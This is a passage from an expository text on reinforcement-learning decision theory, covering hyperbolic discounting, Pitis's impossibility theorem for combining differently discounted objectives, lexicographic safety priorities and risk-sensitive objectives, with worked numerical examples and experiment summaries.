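This makes hyperbolic weights rational, but it doesn't make it rational to change the plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) works out how the belief changes over time. If S(n) is the chance of surviving n days, someone who has survived m days should give day n the weight S(n)/S(m). These are the original weights, all multiplied by the same constant, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. With k = 0.2, the expected rate falls from 0.2 per day at the start to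 less than 0.01 after 100 days. On day 100, $110 tomorrow is then worth about $109, and the person waits as planned.

The theory therefore fits an example from Fedus and colleagues, in which people choose $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow but prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. It doesn't fit an example from Lattimore and Hutter, in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 but, once the 30 days have passed, take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. The theory could explain that change only if those people believed that the risk starts afresh each day.

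The evidence that people discount because of risk is mixed. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of the chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. But death can't be the main risk. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

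This case is consistent with all the axioms, as long as the state records how much time has passed. The discount then depends on the state, and the agent's policy may depend on the time. In endless tasks, however, a reward of 1 per day has infinite value if the weights are 1/(1 + kn). Schultheis and colleagues prove that bounded rewards have a finite value if the weights are 1/(1 + kn) raised to a power greater than one. These weights correspond to a somewhat different belief about the rate.

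### Objectives with different discounts

Suppose an agent adds up the values of two objectives with equal weights, and the first has a discount factor of 0.9 and the second 0.5. Option A gives 1 to the first objective, and option B gives 1.5 to the second. If the agent chooses now, it prefers B. If a step with no reward comes first, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.75, so the agent prefers A. This reversal means the summed value violates memorylessness, even though each objective satisfies it separately.

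Pitis proved in 2023 that no other way of combining the objectives avoids this problem. The theorem asks for a combined preference that satisfies four conditions:

- It obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- It is dynamically consistent.
- It satisfies Pareto indifference, which means that if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- The method of combining works for any set of individual preferences that obey the first two conditions, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

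No combined preference meets all four conditions if there are at least three policies and none of them is a mixture of the other two. The proof relies on John Harsanyi's theorem that, under the first and third conditions, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

Suppose two continuations have equal utility under the second objective but differ by g under the first, which has weight w₁. If the same action precedes both, the first objective's gap becomes γ₁g, so the combined gap is w₁γ₁g. But the combined preference is dynamically consistent, so it has its own discount factor γ for that action, and the combined gap is also γw₁g. Hence γ = γ₁. Exchanging the objectives gives γ = γ₂, so both objectives must have the same discount factor. This contradicts the fourth condition, which allows their factors to differ.

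Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each transition, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. In the example, the weights start at 1 and 1 and become 0.9 and 0.5:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing now | 1 | 1.5 |
| Choosing after one step, as judged in advance | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Choosing after one step, with the original weights | 1 | 1.5 |
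| Choosing after one step, with the new weights | 0.9 | 0.75 |

With the new weights, the agent keeps to a plan that it would change under the original ones. The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective. Once the state includes these numbers, the combined preference satisfies memorylessness again.

The weights matter only relative to each other, so we can also divide both by a common factor and use that factor as the combined discount. With a combined discount of 0.9, for example, the new weights are 1 and about 0.56. Pitis leaves the common factor open as a question of values. The factor doesn't affect any choice between futures that share the same past.

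Pitis illustrates the theorem with a procrastinator. Each day the agent either plays, which earns 0.5 for an objective with factor 0.5, or works, which earns 0.3 for an objective with factor 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, playing once and then working is worth 3.2, and playing twice first is worth 3.18, so the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the agent resets its weights each morning, it makes the same plan every day and plays forever, which is worth only 1. If it carries the weights over, then on the second day working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works.

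Changing the weights this way is the same calculation as updating a belief about a stopping rate. In the promise example, each day's update multiplied the probability of each kind of promise by its chance of surviving that day. Hyperbolic weights are an average of constant discounts, so they behave like a group of objectives with different discounts, and the same memory makes them consistent.

When the objectives stand for different people, the remedy soon gives the less patient person almost no weight. If a household robot combined the wishes of a patient Alice and an impatient Bob this way, Bob's objective, with factor 0.5, would have only about 0.3 percent of the weight of Alice's after ten steps. Bob might accept this on the first day, when he cares little about the future, but he would probably object on the tenth.

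Pitis therefore suggests two compromises that give up some dynamic consistency. One is to reset the weights every N steps. The other, called historical discounting, moves them part of the way back towards their starting values at each step:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight

With η = 0.9 and a combined discount of 0.9, the weight on play settles at 0.2 instead of shrinking to zero. Pitis also tested historical discounting in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to enjoy playing once every ten days. With η = 0.9, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the agent's first-day preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2. An agent that starts afresh every day plays for the first five days and reaches only 2.635.

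### Strict priorities

Some people would say that no amount of convenience justifies any risk of killing someone. Taken literally, this violates continuity. Suppose a robot's fast delivery is worth 100, its slow delivery is worth 1, and a fatal accident is worse than either. Continuity requires some mixture of the fast delivery and the accident to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. But if safety has strict priority, no such mixture exists, because any mixture with a chance of an accident is worse than the slow delivery, and the only mixture without one is the fast delivery itself, which is better.

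Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and keep the other axioms, including memorylessness. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that such preferences still have an expected utility, though it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. We compare two lists in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, looking at the second numbers only if the first are equal.

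The robot's utility needs two numbers: the negative of the accident probability, and the expected reward. If the fast route has a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident and an expected reward of 100, its utility is (−0.001, 100). The slow route has utility (0, 1) and is better because it is safer. If both routes had the same risk, the robot would take the fast one. Shakerinava and colleagues give a similar example with several steps, in which the best policy gives up a high reward for a safer path in one state but pursues the high reward in another state, where both paths are equally safe.

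The utility of a whole trajectory follows the usual formula, except that the reward r(t) is a list and the discount Γ(t) is a matrix:

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h)

With two priorities, the discount maps the continuation's utility (x, y) to (ax, bx + cy), where a and c are positive. The matrix of this map is lower triangular, meaning that the entry above the diagonal is zero.

As in the proof for single numbers, u(t·h) must be an order-preserving transformation of u(h). The second number can't affect the first, because then a large enough reward could make up for a higher risk. The first can affect the second, because the second matters only when the first numbers are equal, and bx is then the same on both sides of the comparison.

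The number b matters when we compare different first steps. Suppose an accident would also cost the robot's owner 50 in money, and insurance against this costs 0.3. Insurance reduces b from 50 to 0. If the risk is one in a hundred either way, going without insurance lowers the second number by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. This is more than the price of the insurance, so the insurance is worth buying. Earlier work usually assumed that b was zero.

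If the number a is 0.9, an accident tomorrow is less bad than the same accident today. This difference has priority over everything else, so the robot would give up any amount of reward to postpone an accident by one step. To prevent this, a designer who thinks an accident is equally bad whenever it happens has to set a to 1.

Adding information to the state cannot reduce these two numbers to one, because the violation already appears in a single choice with no history. A large enough penalty can give the same ranking as the priority for a fixed set of plans. For the two routes, a penalty above 99 ÷ 0.001 = 99,000 per accident is enough. If the risk on the fast route were one in a billion, the penalty would have to exceed 99 billion.

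Strict priority is demanding because, in practice, almost every action slightly changes the risk of an accident, so the first numbers would rarely be equal and the reward would rarely matter. A robot that could lower the risk by one in a billion by staying at home would never deliver anything. Strict priority is more plausible when the designer counts only a few kinds of risk or treats small differences as equal, though many small differences can add up to a large one.

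### Attitudes to risk

A person may also care about how the total reward varies, and not just about its average. One common kind of risk aversion already fits the formula. Suppose rewards add up without discounting, and the utility of a total G is (1 − e^(−βG))/β, where β measures the aversion to risk. Splitting G into the first reward r and the rest gives

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−βr))/β + e^(−βr)u(h)

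This is a transition-dependent discount of e^(−βr). With β = 0.1, the factor is 0.61 for a step that earns 5 and 1.65 for a step that loses 5, so what follows matters less after a gain than after a loss.

The simple form fails when we combine this risk aversion with ordinary discounting. Suppose the discount is a constant 0.9, β = 0.1, and a person chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble is as good as a sure 3.8, so the person prefers the sure 4. If the same choice comes ten steps later, discounting shrinks all the amounts to about a third. The person minds the risk less when the amounts are small, so the gamble is now as good as a sure 4.6 at that date, and the person prefers it to the sure 4. This reversal violates memorylessness, which can be restored by adding the elapsed time to the state.

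Other attitudes to risk also violate independence. Suppose someone judges a lottery by the average of its worst half. They prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 3 or 10, because the worst half of the gamble is 3. Now suppose they first toss a fair coin, getting 20 on heads and their chosen option on tails. The worst half of the combined lottery averages 4 with the sure option and 6.5 with the gamble, so they choose the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they will want to switch to the sure 4.

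Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, describe a method that makes an agent keep to its first plan in such cases. It works for any discount that depends on time and never increases, and for a broad family of risk measures that includes the average of the worst tenth or the worst half. The agent's state includes the time and a number called the stock, which records past rewards. If dₜ is the weight on time t, the stock changes by

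Cₜ₊₁ = (Cₜ + Rₜ₊₁) / (dₜ₊₁/dₜ)

The division puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. The total, including the starting stock, then always equals dₜ times the sum of the present stock and the future return.

The coin example has no discounting, so the stock is a running total. The method chooses a target and scores each plan by that target minus twice the expected shortfall below it. The best target for the gamble is 10. The gamble falls short by 7 with probability ¼, so its score is 10 − 2 × 1.75 = 6.5, the same as the average of its worst half. The agent starts with a stock of −10, which doesn't change if the coin lands the wrong way. The sure 4 would then leave it 6 short, and the gamble would leave it 3.5 short on average, so the agent takes the gamble as planned.

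For a fixed target, the agent maximizes the expected utility of a total, and adding the time and the stock to the state restores the simple form. A designer could give the whole utility as a reward at the last step and use a discount of one until then. But the richer state doesn't restore independence, because the best target depends on the whole plan. Moghimi and colleagues search for the best target over a grid of possible values.

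They prove that working backwards from a known last step finds the best policy for each target. For endless tasks, they consider the exponential risk aversion above and an agent that ignores risk from some step T onwards. This agent loses little when T is large, because discounting makes distant rewards small. The loss is at most βΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the total discount weight on the steps where the agent ignores risk. With β = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant discount of 0.9, the bound is about 0.18 for T = 20 and 0.003 for T = 40.

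In one of their experiments, an investor starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through, or another for 150 at the end, which is worth twice as much. These are the results over 30 periods:

| Investor | Buys the early goal | Buys the late goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, no discounting | 23% | 74% |
| Average reward, constant 0.99 | 28% | 70% |
| Average reward, hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | 44% | 59% |
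| Worst tenth, no discounting | 89% | 6% |
| Worst tenth, hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | 84% | 9% |

This experiment is weak evidence for Moghimi and colleagues' conclusion that constant discounting fails to capture preference reversals. Only two dates carry rewards, and the hyperbolic weight on the second is 0.7 times the weight on the first. A constant discount of about 0.9765 gives the same ratio over 15 periods and would lead an investor who maximizes the average to the same choices. Distinguishing the two kinds of discount would require a comparison across several horizons. The results show that attitudes to risk can matter much more than the discount. Investors who care about the worst tenth of outcomes usually buy the early goal as soon as they can afford it, whichever discount they use.

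Moghimi and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 50 Atari games. The agents maximize average reward, so the experiment tests the treatment of time but not of risk. Fedus and colleagues had approximated hyperbolic discounting by learning values for several constant discounts and averaging them with fixed weights. Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply each weight by its own discount at every step, the rule Pitis derived for groups of objectives. Their agent scored higher than the fixed-weight agent in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 percent. When the fixed-weight agent was also given the time, the new agent still scored higher in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8 percent.

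It also beat an agent with a constant discount of 0.99 in 40 games, though that agent couldn't see the time. Part of the advantage may come from patience rather than consistency. As a game goes on, the weights shift towards the largest discounts. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 and equal starting weights, the second has 99 percent of the weight after 50 steps. The agent therefore looks further and further ahead, which could raise its score in a long game even if nobody had hyperbolic preferences about the result.
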